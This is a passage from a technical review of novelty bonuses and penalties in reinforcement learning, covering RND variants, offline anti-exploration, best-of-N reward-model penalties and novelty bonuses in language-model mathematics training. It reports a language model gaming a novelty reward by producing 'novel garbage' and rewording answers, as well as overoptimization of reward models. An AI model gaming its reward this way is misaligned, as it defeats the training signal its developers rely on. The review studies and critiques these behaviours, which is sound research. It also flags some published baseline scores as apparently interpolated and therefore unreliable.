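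Published agents had differed in learning algorithm, network and amount of training, so nobody could tell how much of a score came from the bonus. The benchmark tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, using 200 million training frames and five runs per game. It compared RND, the CTS and PixelCNN pseudo-counts, and a bonus based on errors in predicting the next frame's learned features. The baseline, ε-greedy, takes a random action some of the time.

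On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses eventually beat the ε-greedy baseline. RND averaged close to 5,000 points, as did both of the older pseudo-count methods. On the other hard games with rare rewards, the bonuses did not clearly differ from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy won by a wide margin. The methods that did better on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the whole suite of games.

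These are some of the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | Next-frame error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 954 | 951 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 680 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 3,332 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
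| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 66,996 | 0 | 52,254 | 58,349 |

The CTS bonus nearly quadrupled the baseline's score in Seaquest but ruined the agent's performance in Robotank and Elevator Action. The ranking of the bonuses in this table differs between games.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the bonuses too large for easier games. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore tuned CTS and RND again on five other games, including Pong and Breakout, but the bonuses still helped in only a few games. Training for a billion frames didn't improve any method on the hard games, except RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and some scores fell. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse after a while, leaving the agent with little incentive to explore.

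The benchmark is a limited test of RND. The 2019 version notes that it used only the bonus formula, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues found critical to their results. Rainbow may also make a bonus redundant, because it replays rare and surprising experiences more often. Still, the results are good evidence that a gain on one game doesn't predict better exploration on others.

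Game scores are poor evidence about exploitation. A score of 0 in Elevator Action is consistent with the agent abandoning the game to collect bonus, but a correct bonus that was too large could have the same effect. Robotank and Elevator Action would be good games for the visit comparison, since something clearly went wrong in both.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu) compared bonuses in environments whose layout changes every episode. It found that bonuses based on all past experience and bonuses based only on the current episode succeed in different settings. The earlier *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) showed that several successful methods for such environments depend critically on a count that restarts with each episode. If a method combines such a count with a learned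 novelty score, the designer should train an agent on the count alone before attributing the method's success to the learned score.

### Busy frames without randomness

Kim and colleagues' Treasure Hunt is the closest controlled case of a policy settling on frames because of how they look. Agents with RND and other common bonuses often stopped moving or stayed near the corners that produced boxes of noise. The researchers also highlighted which parts of an image most affected each network's output. After 10,000 updates, the policy networks of these agents still responded strongly to the boxes, while the network trained with the paper's own method responded mostly to the agent's position and to places where the next item might be.

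This makes it likely that the boxes kept the agents there. But each box contained fresh random pixels, so the experiment shows an effect of noise, not of complexity. It also had no agent with true counts. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the behavior came from the bonus, since an agent that stands still may have failed to learn anything.

We don't know whether a policy would settle on frames that are busy or unlike the rest of the game but contain nothing random. If the earlier scaling argument is right, RND gives high-contrast frames too large a bonus at first, but the predictor then learns those frames faster, so a policy might spend extra time on them only briefly.

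To test whether the policy is exploiting the errors, an experimenter could use a corridor with a room at each end, both the same size and the same distance from the start. One room has a plain background and the other a fixed, high-contrast mosaic. The game gives no reward and each square's appearance never changes, so an agent with a bonus based on true visit counts should divide its time about equally between the rooms. The experimenter trains agents with the RND bonus, the true-count bonus, random rewards and no bonus, and swaps the two backgrounds in half the runs.

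A second version would test randomness by changing the mosaic at every step, choosing from 10 patterns, then 1,000, then an unlimited number. The pattern would not affect the counts. If RND agents prefer the busy room only when there are many patterns, variety is the cause. If they prefer it even when the mosaic never changes, complexity alone is enough. Replacing the mosaic with a plain background in a shade that appears nowhere else in the game would test unfamiliar appearance in the same way.

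The number of runs matters because agents differ a lot between seeds. If the share of time in the busy room has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, then with ten runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A gap of 20 points would then be convincing, but a gap of 5 would not.

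## Novelty scores as penalties and in language-model training

A designer can also subtract a novelty score from the reward, so that the policy avoids whatever looks unfamiliar. Designers mainly do this when training without new data, where the policy cannot gather experience that would reveal errors in the score.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, without acting in the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi et al., 2021) names healthcare, autonomous driving and education as areas where letting an agent collect its own data may be infeasible.

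Many algorithms learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, they train Q(s, a) toward

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action a′, including actions that never occur in the dataset. For those, the estimate is pure extrapolation.

Suppose action A appears in the dataset at s′, with a true value of 5 and an estimate of 5. Action B never appears there. Its true value is 2, but the network's estimate is 8. With r = 0 and γ = 0.99, the training target for the previous step is 7.92 instead of 4.95. The previous step is then overestimated too, and the error spreads backward through the data. An online agent would try B, get little reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction.

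Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract a novelty score b to prevent this, and they call the approach anti-exploration. The place where the score enters matters. Subtracting it from the recorded reward r would do almost nothing, because the recorded action is in the dataset and its score is close to zero. They subtract it from the value of the next action instead:

r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

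Both versions would lead to the same policy if an algorithm could compute exact values for every state and action. With a fixed dataset, only the second version penalizes the actions that cause the problem.

Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 8 before the novelty penalty b is subtracted. If b is 0 for A and 4 for B, the policy compares 5 with 4 and correctly picks A. If the estimator underrates B's novelty and gives it a penalty of only 1, the policy compares 5 with 7 and picks B. The policy therefore gains when the estimator underrates novelty, which is the opposite of the error it would exploit under a novelty bonus.

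| Error | Novelty as a bonus, with new data | Novelty as a penalty, with a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| False novelty | The policy goes there, and the data it collects usually lowers the score | The policy avoids a choice that the dataset supports |
| False familiarity | The policy has little reason to go there | The policy can pick the choice for its inflated value, and no new data corrects it |

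The two errors also differ in how much value the policy loses. Suppose the dataset contains a third action, C, with a true value of 6 and a mistaken penalty of 2. The policy chooses A over C and loses 1 in value. False familiarity can cause a much larger loss, because the estimate for an unseen action can exceed its true value by any amount.

A larger penalty weight helps only if the novelty score isn't zero. Multiplying the weight by 4 raises B's penalty from 1 to 4, which makes the policy choose A again, but it also raises C's mistaken penalty from 2 to 8.

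### The dispute over RND

RND was an obvious candidate for the penalty, with both networks receiving the state and the action. Rezaeifar and colleagues trained it on data collected by a medium-skill policy controlling a simulated two-legged robot. They then scored the recorded actions and three kinds of altered action: random actions, recorded actions with added noise, and recorded actions shuffled between states. The RND scores for recorded and altered actions barely differed.

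They had more success with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and reconstructs it given the state. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for altered actions and rose with the amount of noise. An agent penalized by this error averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks and 42.6 on robot-hand tasks, compared with 52.3 and 40.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), the leading earlier method. The spread between runs was about 8 points, so neither gap means much.

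Rezaeifar and colleagues suggested that RND suits images, for which random networks are known to produce useful features, and that applying it to continuous actions is not straightforward. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on the same dataset and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 Q-networks. The target and predictor were both four-layer networks that took the state and action joined into a single input.

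They searched the earlier team's published code for a cause, and the only difference they found was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor too small to copy the target can score recorded actions as high as altered ones. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the 2021 paper doesn't list the RND settings behind its published figure.

### Whether the policy could minimize the penalty

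RND passed that test but did not work well as a penalty. When Nikulin and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, the agent scored below CQL. They suspected that the policy couldn't find the actions with low penalties.

A policy trained with a novelty bonus acts, receives a score and adjusts. SAC's policy update instead differentiates the penalty with respect to the action and shifts the action to lower the penalty. This works only if the gradient leads to familiar actions from wherever the policy starts. A histogram of scores can look fine even if the gradients between the recorded actions don't lead to familiar ones.

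To test this, they removed the Q-estimates and trained the policy only to lower the penalty and earn SAC's usual reward for varied actions. The recorded actions have the lowest penalties, so a policy that succeeded would imitate them. They ran this on three robot datasets with three runs each. With all but one of the target designs they compared, the penalty stayed much higher than for recorded actions, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones during training.

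The design that worked used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). The action passes through the target network, and the state sets a multiplier and a shift for each unit in a hidden layer:

new value = multiplier(state) × old value + shift(state)

If an action gives a unit the value 2, one state might scale and shift it to 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and another to −1 × 2 + 0 = −2. The state therefore changes how the target responds to an action, rather than just supplying extra input values. With this target, the policy reduced the penalty and closely imitated the recorded actions.

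A toy problem with four states, each with recorded actions in one corner of a square, showed the difference in slopes. With the joined-list target, the slopes were noisy and led to the right corner only from nearby, while with FiLM they led there from anywhere in the square. Nikulin and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions about larger problems from this small example.

The final agent, SAC-RND, finishes RND training on the dataset and then freezes both networks, so forgetting and feature drift can't occur while the policy learns. The target uses FiLM just before its last layer. The predictor's first layer combines state and action through products of their entries. The predictor is no larger than the target, because a larger one sometimes matched the target on actions outside the dataset, making those actions look familiar.

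| Method | Average on 18 locomotion datasets | Average on 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-RND | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Best ensemble method in the comparison | 85.7 | 83.6 |

The ensemble methods for locomotion need between 20 and 500 Q-networks, while SAC-RND uses two. Most of SAC-RND's improvement over the original RND design seems to come from the target. On six of the locomotion datasets, a FiLM target with the original concatenation predictor averaged 89.6, compared with 85.1 for CQL. The original RND design scored below CQL.

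These scores depend on tuning that a real offline problem may not allow. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each dataset, and the best values for the locomotion tasks ranged from 0.1 to 25. Finding the best weight requires running trained policies in the environment, and they estimate that satisfactory results need at least five such trials. Later offline agents have used distributional RND and random Fourier targets for the same purpose.

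The original RND agent's failure doesn't look like exploitation. A policy exploiting false familiarity would have reached a low penalty far from any recorded action, but in the test without Q-estimates the penalty stayed high. The FiLM policy had a low penalty close to recorded actions, which also suggests that it wasn't exploiting errors, but the test had no Q-estimates to push it toward other actions.

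A stricter check would run the full agent in a simulator. For each action the policy chooses, the designer would log the penalty, the distance to the nearest recorded action in a similar state, and the gap between the estimated value and the reward that follows. Large gaps on distant actions with low penalties would be evidence that the policy exploits the penalty's errors.

### Penalizing unusual answers from a language model

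Best-of-N sampling from a language model has a similar problem. The model generates N answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, as with the ten equally novel rooms in the earlier example. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 1.4 standard deviations too high with 8 answers and 3.0 with 512.

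*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts an RND-style error from the reward model's score. A small predictor learns to reproduce the output of the reward model's first ten layers, rather than a random network's output. It trains on up to 5,000 answers that the language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generates for grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. These answers stand in for the reward model's training data. The predictor then stays fixed, and its squared error on a new answer is the penalty.

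They tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), with N from 1 to 512. Each cell below shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
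| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The penalty reduces the damage from large N but doesn't remove it. Accuracy with both scores still fell by 1.5 points on GSM8K and by 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the lowest penalty worked better. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes unreliable on problems far harder than those it trained on.

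The penalty measures how much an answer resembles the language model's usual answers to GSM8K problems, not whether the answer is right. A common mistake in the usual style should therefore score as more familiar than a correct but unusual solution. Choosing by the penalty alone means choosing a typical answer, which helps when typical answers are often right.

Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer after a particular marker. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems most answers contain the right number but some break this format, and that the penalty filters those out. In their examples, the reward model ranked long, wrong answers without the marker highly, while the penalty ranked them low. Nobody tested how much of the gain a simple format check would deliver, such as choosing at random among the answers that contain the marker.

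Yu and colleagues found that a random network was a much worse target than the reward model's features. They mixed the reward model's score and the penalty in different proportions on GSM8K. At N = 512, the best mixture reached 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target, while no mixture exceeded 74.9% with a random network. No mixture with the random target beat the reward model's own peak of 78.9% at any N. They conclude that the target's features must carry meaning relevant to the task.

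The predictors that fitted the target most closely gave the least useful penalties. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had an error of 0.127 on the target and reached 80.2% and 78.4% accuracy at N = 512. Simpler predictors had errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think that the larger predictors reconstruct even unfamiliar answers too well, much like the oversized predictors in the robot experiments. However, the accuracy differences are only a few points, and among the simpler predictors the one with the lowest error did best at N = 512.

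Their theoretical result covers a different case from their experiments. They assume that the reward model is exactly right about the features that matter but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. In the simplest version, an answer has a quality q and an irrelevant trait u, both standard normal, and the reward model's score is q + u. Choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gives an average quality of about 2.15, compared with 3.04 when choosing by q. Subtracting |u| from the score raises the average quality to at least 2.24.

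In this setting, ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, but more slowly than it should, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy that the method is meant to prevent. The proof that RND can measure the size of u also assumes a random target, a version that did badly in practice.

### A novelty bonus in mathematics training

Developers also use novelty bonuses when training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model can only learn from solutions it produces, so a bonus for unfamiliar ones might help.

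Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tried an RND bonus on language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The bonus uses the layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, with each layer's lists averaged over the solution but not the question. Each of the three layers has its own small RND target and predictor, and the bonus is the average of the three errors. Punjwani and Goldblum report that several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

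Random targets may work better here than in best-of-N because the random network receives features that the language model has already learned. Yu and colleagues also believe that an earlier novelty bonus for language-model reasoning had mixed results because its developers trained the novelty module from scratch.

These features come from the model being trained, so they can drift, and the predictor takes only one training step per model update. The earlier check with stored frames would work here with a few hundred stored solutions instead.

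The clearest sign of exploitation came when Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus for every attempt. Training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". They give no figures or sample texts for this, so it isn't clear what the garbage looked like or how often it appeared.

Punjwani and Goldblum trained with DAPO, which compares 16 attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one attempt is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the other 15 are wrong and get −1, for an average of −0.875. If one wrong attempt also gets a bonus of 0.3 for strange text, its reward of −0.7 is above average, and training makes the strange text more likely. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers.

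That rule doesn't stop a model from wrapping a correct answer in unusual but useless text. They report that the bonus typically made solutions less faithful, meaning that the reasoning supported the final answer less well. The bonus also made the wrong answers more varied. Over 64 attempts at a competition problem, the smallest model gave about 9 different final answers before training, 12.6 after training with a bonus weight of 0.5, and 23.6 with a weight of 2. Each of these problems has one correct answer, so nearly all the additional answers were wrong.

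Punjwani and Goldblum also worry about damage that the reward can't detect. A mathematics checker tests only a small part of what a language model knows, so the model could lose unrelated knowledge without losing reward. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, therefore uses two copies of the model:

1. An explorer trains with the novelty bonus for 200 updates.
2. A filter keeps its correct solutions that finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. For each problem it keeps only the shortest, up to 500 in total.
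3. A student, which starts from the original model, learns to imitate those solutions.
4. The student then trains for 100 updates on correctness alone.

A longer version repeats the cycle and can run several explorers in parallel. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with the bonus added | Explorer and student, one round | Explorers and students, several rounds |
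|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.42 | 45.63 | 45.08 | 48.93 | 51.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.06 | 62.58 | 62.20 | 64.69 | 66.50 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 27.95 | 29.63 | 29.21 | 32.16 | 34.76 |

Taken at face value, adding the bonus directly lowered the score by about half a point, and separating exploration from optimization raised it by several points. But strangely, all 21 published averages for DAPO with the bonus are within 0.01 points of three-quarters of the DAPO score plus a quarter of the score before training. These averages cover three models and seven numbers of attempts per problem. For Qwen3-1.7B, 0.75 × 45.63 + 0.25 × 43.42 = 45.08.

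Another baseline, DAPO with four times as many updates, scores exactly halfway between ordinary DAPO and the one-round method in all 21 cases. Separate training runs shouldn't produce such exact averages, which suggests that both baselines were interpolated from other rows. Unless Punjwani and Goldblum can explain the pattern, those scores are not evidence about what the bonus does.

They report other evidence, in less detail, that the direct bonus does harm. Across three runs at each of several bonus weights, average mathematics accuracy was lower than with DAPO alone. On tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, the model trained with the bonus did worse than before training, although they describe the drops as modest. Its solutions shared fewer phrases with one another but were no more accurate, which fits their suggestion that a model can make the same approach look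 new by rewording it.

The filter seems to matter a lot. On 30 competition problems, the full method scored 52.76%, compared with 49.79% when the student learned from unfiltered solutions and 50.05% for DAPO alone. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty scores lowered the average over the five benchmarks by at most 1.6 points. The published tables include no explorer trained without a bonus, so they don't show how much of the gain came from novelty and how much from imitating short, correct solutions.

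## Choosing a repair

A repair for one error often leaves another in place or makes it worse, so the designer first needs to know whether the score doesn't depend on visit counts, fails on unvisited places, changes with irrelevant detail, or rises again after training.

### Counting with coin flips

Coin-flip counting, the method of Lobel and colleagues, uses random labels to control how fast the bonus falls with repeated visits.

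Each time the agent reaches a state, the program flips a coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, with the frame. The network learns to predict these labels from the frames. For each state, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of its labels. After one visit that average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After many visits the labels nearly cancel, so the square is close to 0.

After three visits, there are eight equally likely sequences of signs:

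| Signs | Sequences | Average | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 2 | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| Two alike, one different | 6 | 1/3 or −1/3 | 1/9 |

The expected square is (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/9) / 8 = 1/3, or one over the number of visits. The same holds for any number of visits N, so the square root estimates the ideal 1/√N bonus.

One coin gives a very noisy estimate, because after three visits the square is either 1 or 1/9, never the true value of 1/3. The network therefore predicts 20 coins for each state, and the program averages the 20 squares. After three visits, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Other random labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would also work, but Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the least noise.

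The labels stay fixed after the visit, so the network can train on shuffled batches and reuse each frame many times. The theory of density-model pseudo-counts does not allow either practice.

Lobel and colleagues added prioritized sampling to train the network more on rarely visited states. A state with 1,000 visits fills 1,000 places in the memory, so uniform sampling would devote most of the training to states that no longer matter for exploration. Prioritized sampling gives more weight to frames with a high estimated bonus and to frames the network has rarely trained on. The extra weight hardly changes each state's average label, so the estimated count still converges to the correct value.

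The other addition corrects the near-zero bonus that the network tends to give very unfamiliar frames. Lobel and colleagues add a random prior, which is the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its average square is 1. An unfamiliar frame then starts with a pseudo-count of about 1, and training removes the prior's effect on frames the agent has seen. Without either addition, the bonus was accurate for states with more than five visits but wrong for the newest ones.

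#### What coin-flip counting leaves

A linear version of the network shows which errors remain. Suppose the agent has seen the input (1, 0) 100 times and (0, 1) four times. Lobel and colleagues' formula for this case gives a new input (0.6, 0.8) an inverse count of

0.6²/100 + 0.8²/4 ≈ 0.164

That gives a pseudo-count of about 6 and a bonus of 0.40 for an input the agent has never seen. The input (2, 0), which is (1, 0) with twice the contrast, has a pseudo-count of 25 instead of 100, so its bonus doubles. A linear prior wouldn't fix either error, because the trained part learns to cancel it in both directions.

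Real networks aren't linear, but the ordinary random priors that Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested also failed between clusters of training points. Coin-flip counting may therefore give too low a bonus to a new room that resembles two familiar ones. Lobel and colleagues tested accuracy only on visited states, so their results don't show whether this happens.

#### Results on robot tasks and Montezuma's Revenge

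The Fetch tasks use a simulated robot arm that pushes, slides or lifts an object to a goal. Lobel and colleagues tested nine settings (three tasks at three levels of difficulty), with nine runs each. Coin-flip counting beat RND in six settings and tied in one, and both beat SAC without a bonus in all nine.

The Ant task puts a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, and the four Adroit tasks use a simulated hand to open a door, swing a hammer, turn a pen or move a ball. Coin-flip counting beat SAC on all five tasks and RND on four. The gains over RND were largest in the Ant maze and the ball task, where SAC never found any reward. In each group of robot tasks, Lobel and colleagues tried four bonus sizes for both coin-flip counting and RND, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair.

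Coin-flip counting comfortably beat the Rainbow baseline on the standard Montezuma's Revenge, but it did not beat the other bonuses. It did beat RND when the game repeated the agent's previous action more often than usual, although those tests used only five runs per setting. A designer whose environment has little randomness may gain nothing from switching to coin-flip counting.

The method's main drawback is its memory use. For Montezuma's Revenge, it stored 20 million frames, and Lobel and colleagues reserved 160 GB per run instead of the usual 16 GB. Its running time was similar to that of the other methods. It still performed respectably when it stored only 5 million frames.

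### Several random targets

RND uses a single random target network, and Yang and colleagues trace two faults to this. Before training, frames get different bonuses when they should all get the same one (the "initial" bonus inconsistency). After training, the bonuses don't match how often each frame occurred (the "final" inconsistency). Their method, distributional RND, uses ten fixed random networks. Each time a frame occurs, the program picks one of the ten at random and trains the predictor toward that network's output. Over many visits, the predictor's output approaches the average of the ten networks' outputs.

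The bonus has two terms. Let f be the predictor's output for a frame, μ the average of the ten targets' outputs and B the average of their squares. The distance term is ‖f − μ‖². The count term is

√((f² − μ²) / (B − μ²))

and the bonus is 0.9 times the distance term plus 0.1 times the count term. Yang and colleagues prove that the fraction under the root equals 1/N on average if the predictor has learned the mean of its labels exactly.

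Suppose there are only two targets, with outputs 1 and 3, so μ is 2 and B is 5. After one visit, the predictor has learned either 1 or 3, and the fraction is −3 or 5. Its average is 1, the right answer, but −3 has no real square root. Combining many outputs makes negative values rarer.

The fraction in the count term estimates 1/N after N visits, but its noise shrinks only as 1/√N, so the noise grows relative to the estimate as visits accumulate. Yang and colleagues, however, say that the count term becomes more reliable with more visits, because its variance shrinks to zero. If there are ten independent targets with a mean output of zero and 512 independent outputs, as many as the Atari agents used, the noise is as large as 1/N after somewhat more than 1,000 visits. The noise matters because the distance term eventually falls to about a hundredth of the count term, which then supplies over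 90% of the bonus.

Having more targets should also make the starting scores more even, and in Yang and colleagues' measurements the scores did become more even relative to one another. The formula for a linear network doesn't explain this relative change. It gives an expected starting score proportional to (1 + 1/n) times the squared length of the input, where n is the number of targets. Going from one target to ten reduces 1 + 1/n from 2 to 1.1, which shrinks the gap between a dark frame and a bright one but leaves the ratio of their scores unchanged. The ratio is what matters to the policy, because RND divides all scores by a common scale.

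#### How distributional RND performed

With PPO, distributional RND learned faster than RND and reached higher final scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture, over five runs each. It also did better than the alternatives on the Fetch tasks and most Adroit tasks, particularly hammer and ball, but its advantage on pen was unclear.

Coin-flip counting was one of those alternatives, but Yang and colleagues tested only its basic formula. They left out prioritized sampling because PPO has no replay buffer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better when each runs as designed.

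Distributional RND's ten target networks stay fixed during training, so its running time was about the same as RND's. But in a small configuration with two-dimensional inputs, Jeong and colleagues counted 70,752 parameters for distributional RND and 17,024 for RND. Distributional RND also doesn't reliably detect holes in the data.

### Labels from a normal distribution

In random distribution distillation, Fang and colleagues replace the ten networks with one random network that outputs a mean μ, and add normally distributed noise of fixed variance σ² to μ at every visit. The bonus is the mean squared difference between the predictor's outputs and μ. If the predictor is fully trained, the expected bonus after N visits is σ²/N.

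In the two-target example, the labels' variance is 1, so dividing the squared distance from μ by it gives (1 − 2)² = 1 or (3 − 2)² = 1. Both are the correct estimate after one visit, whereas distributional RND's fraction gave −3 or 5. Fang and colleagues prove that their statistic never has more variance than that fraction.

The method includes RND as a special case. If σ is close to zero, the labels no longer vary and only RND's prediction error remains. A large σ makes the count more prominent, but Fang and colleagues avoid large values because the predictor may then fail to converge.

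Three errors remain:

- The bonus shrinks as 1/N, faster than the ideal bonus, although a designer could take the square root.
- Fang and colleagues limit the bonus from above by σ²/N plus a term for incomplete training. An upper limit can't prevent false familiarity.
- On an unvisited frame, the score depends on how well the predictor extrapolates μ. Since μ comes from an ordinary random network, the gaps between familiar places probably remain.

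Fang and colleagues report that the method explores better than earlier methods, based mainly on comparisons of episode returns. They also plotted where the agent went in MountainCar, a simple control task, which is closer to comparing the states that agents visit.

### A target that is harder to extrapolate

RND gives low scores in gaps because the predictor can guess the target's output there. Jeong and colleagues replace the random network with waves of random frequency and phase, known as random Fourier features. Output j for input x is

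√2 cos(ω_j · x + b_j)

where the frequencies ω_j come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/α and the phases b_j are uniform. The similarity between the target's outputs at two inputs then depends only on the distance between them:

similarity = exp(−distance² / (2α²))

The bandwidth α sets how far apart two inputs must be before the target at one is little help in predicting the target at the other. Their similarity is 0.61 at a distance of α, 0.14 at 2α and 0.01 at 3α.

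This changes the earlier example of a hole between two training frames. The new frame had a similarity of 0.7 to each of them in both networks, and its score was 0.02. With a Fourier target, the predictor's similarity might still be 0.7 while the target's falls to 0.2. The kernel formula then gives

1 − 2(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2) + (0.49 + 0.49) = 1.42

The frame now scores higher than one that doesn't resemble the training data at all. The higher score is correct if the frame shows a new room, but not if it shows the same room with a flickering lamp.

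Larger bandwidths blur nearby places together, and smaller ones give sharp but noisy scores. Replacing the normal distribution of frequencies with three other distributions made no clear difference in the two-dimensional tests, so the bandwidth matters more than the exact formula. The target also takes less memory. In the small configuration, it needed 192 fixed numbers instead of a network with 8,512.

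#### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

A suitable bandwidth depends on the distances between data points. Jeong and colleagues searched for bandwidths and selected values ranging from 0.001 in some robot mazes to 3 in some locomotion datasets. They later proposed standardizing every input dimension, computing the median distance between pairs of data points, and trying a half, a third and a fifth of that distance as α.

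In tests on 17 locomotion datasets, half the median distance did about as well as the best searched value on 10. Either a half or a third of the median did so on 14, and at least one of the three candidates did so on each of the 17. The rule reduces the search, but the designer still has to run policies to see which candidate works and how large the penalty should be.

#### Atari, Fetch and offline results

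In online tests, Jeong and colleagues compared PPO with no bonus, RND, distributional RND and the Fourier version over five runs per task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the Fourier agent kept improving after the others leveled off. It learned faster early on in Venture and Freeway and did about as well as the other bonuses in Frogger. On the Fetch tasks, it solved reaching fastest, was the only method to reach 80% success on pushing within the training budget, and did best on picking up and placing an object. On sliding, all the methods ended up about equal.

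The bandwidth had a large effect on some of these results. In the Fetch tests, agents with a bandwidth of 2 or 3 took over 75% longer to reach 50% success than agents with a bandwidth of 1.

For offline learning, the Fourier score serves as a penalty. These are the average scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets:

| Agent | 18 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
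| RND, as given by Jeong and colleagues | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| RND, as reported by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| Fourier target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

Both RND rows are for an agent with feature-wise conditioning. Jeong and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers, and these are lower than the scores Nikulin and colleagues first published. Compared with the original scores, the Fourier target gains 2.6 points on locomotion and nothing on the mazes. It leads distributional RND by 1.9 points on locomotion, but nearly a third of that lead comes from a single dataset, where it scored 101.7 against 91.0. Its bandwidth and penalty weight were also chosen separately for each dataset.

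### When irrelevant variation looks new

Jeong and colleagues warn that their repair doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem and that a small bandwidth can make it worse. Suppose part of the observation varies at random with standard deviation σ in q independent dimensions, while the part that matters stays the same. The average similarity between two sightings of that one state is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

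With 100 flickering pixels and σ = 1, the similarity between two sightings of the same place is 0.78 at a bandwidth of 20, 0.37 at 10 and 0.02 at 5. At a bandwidth of 5, the target responds to each sighting as if it were a different place, so the policy can keep collecting the bonus there unless the predictor learns to generalize across the flicker.

The median-distance rule does not prevent this. If the flicker accounts for most of the distance between frames, half the median distance is about 7, and the similarity between two sightings is only 0.14.

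A wide bandwidth hides the flicker, but also small changes that matter. Suppose a new line of dialogue changes 60 pixels by one unit each, and moving water changes 300. With a bandwidth of 10, the frame with new dialogue has a similarity of 0.74 to the old frame, and the frame with moved water has 0.22. The water therefore looks more novel than the dialogue, and no bandwidth can reverse that order, because the water frames are farther apart. Diaz-Bone and colleagues accordingly recommend a distance-based kernel only where distance is a meaningful measure of similarity.

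Jeong and colleagues propose a separate, wider bandwidth for the irrelevant dimensions, which must first be identified. They suggest doing this with repeated observations of the same state, deliberately altered copies of frames, or features that are already insensitive to the variation, but they have not tested any of these methods.

#### Features that ignore it

The other option is to compute novelty on features that leave out the irrelevant detail. In Kim and colleagues' tests with cluttered images and boxes of noise, such features did better than RND, but learning them required labels or the game's reward. Inverse-dynamics features can be learned without labels or reward.

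Features can also discard something important, such as a line of dialogue that has no immediate effect on reward or movement. If the encoder is still training, the features also drift. A pretrained encoder avoids drift, but as Jeong and colleagues point out, its earlier training determines which inputs it treats as similar, and the designer can't tune this directly.

### Cheaper changes

#### Replaying old frames

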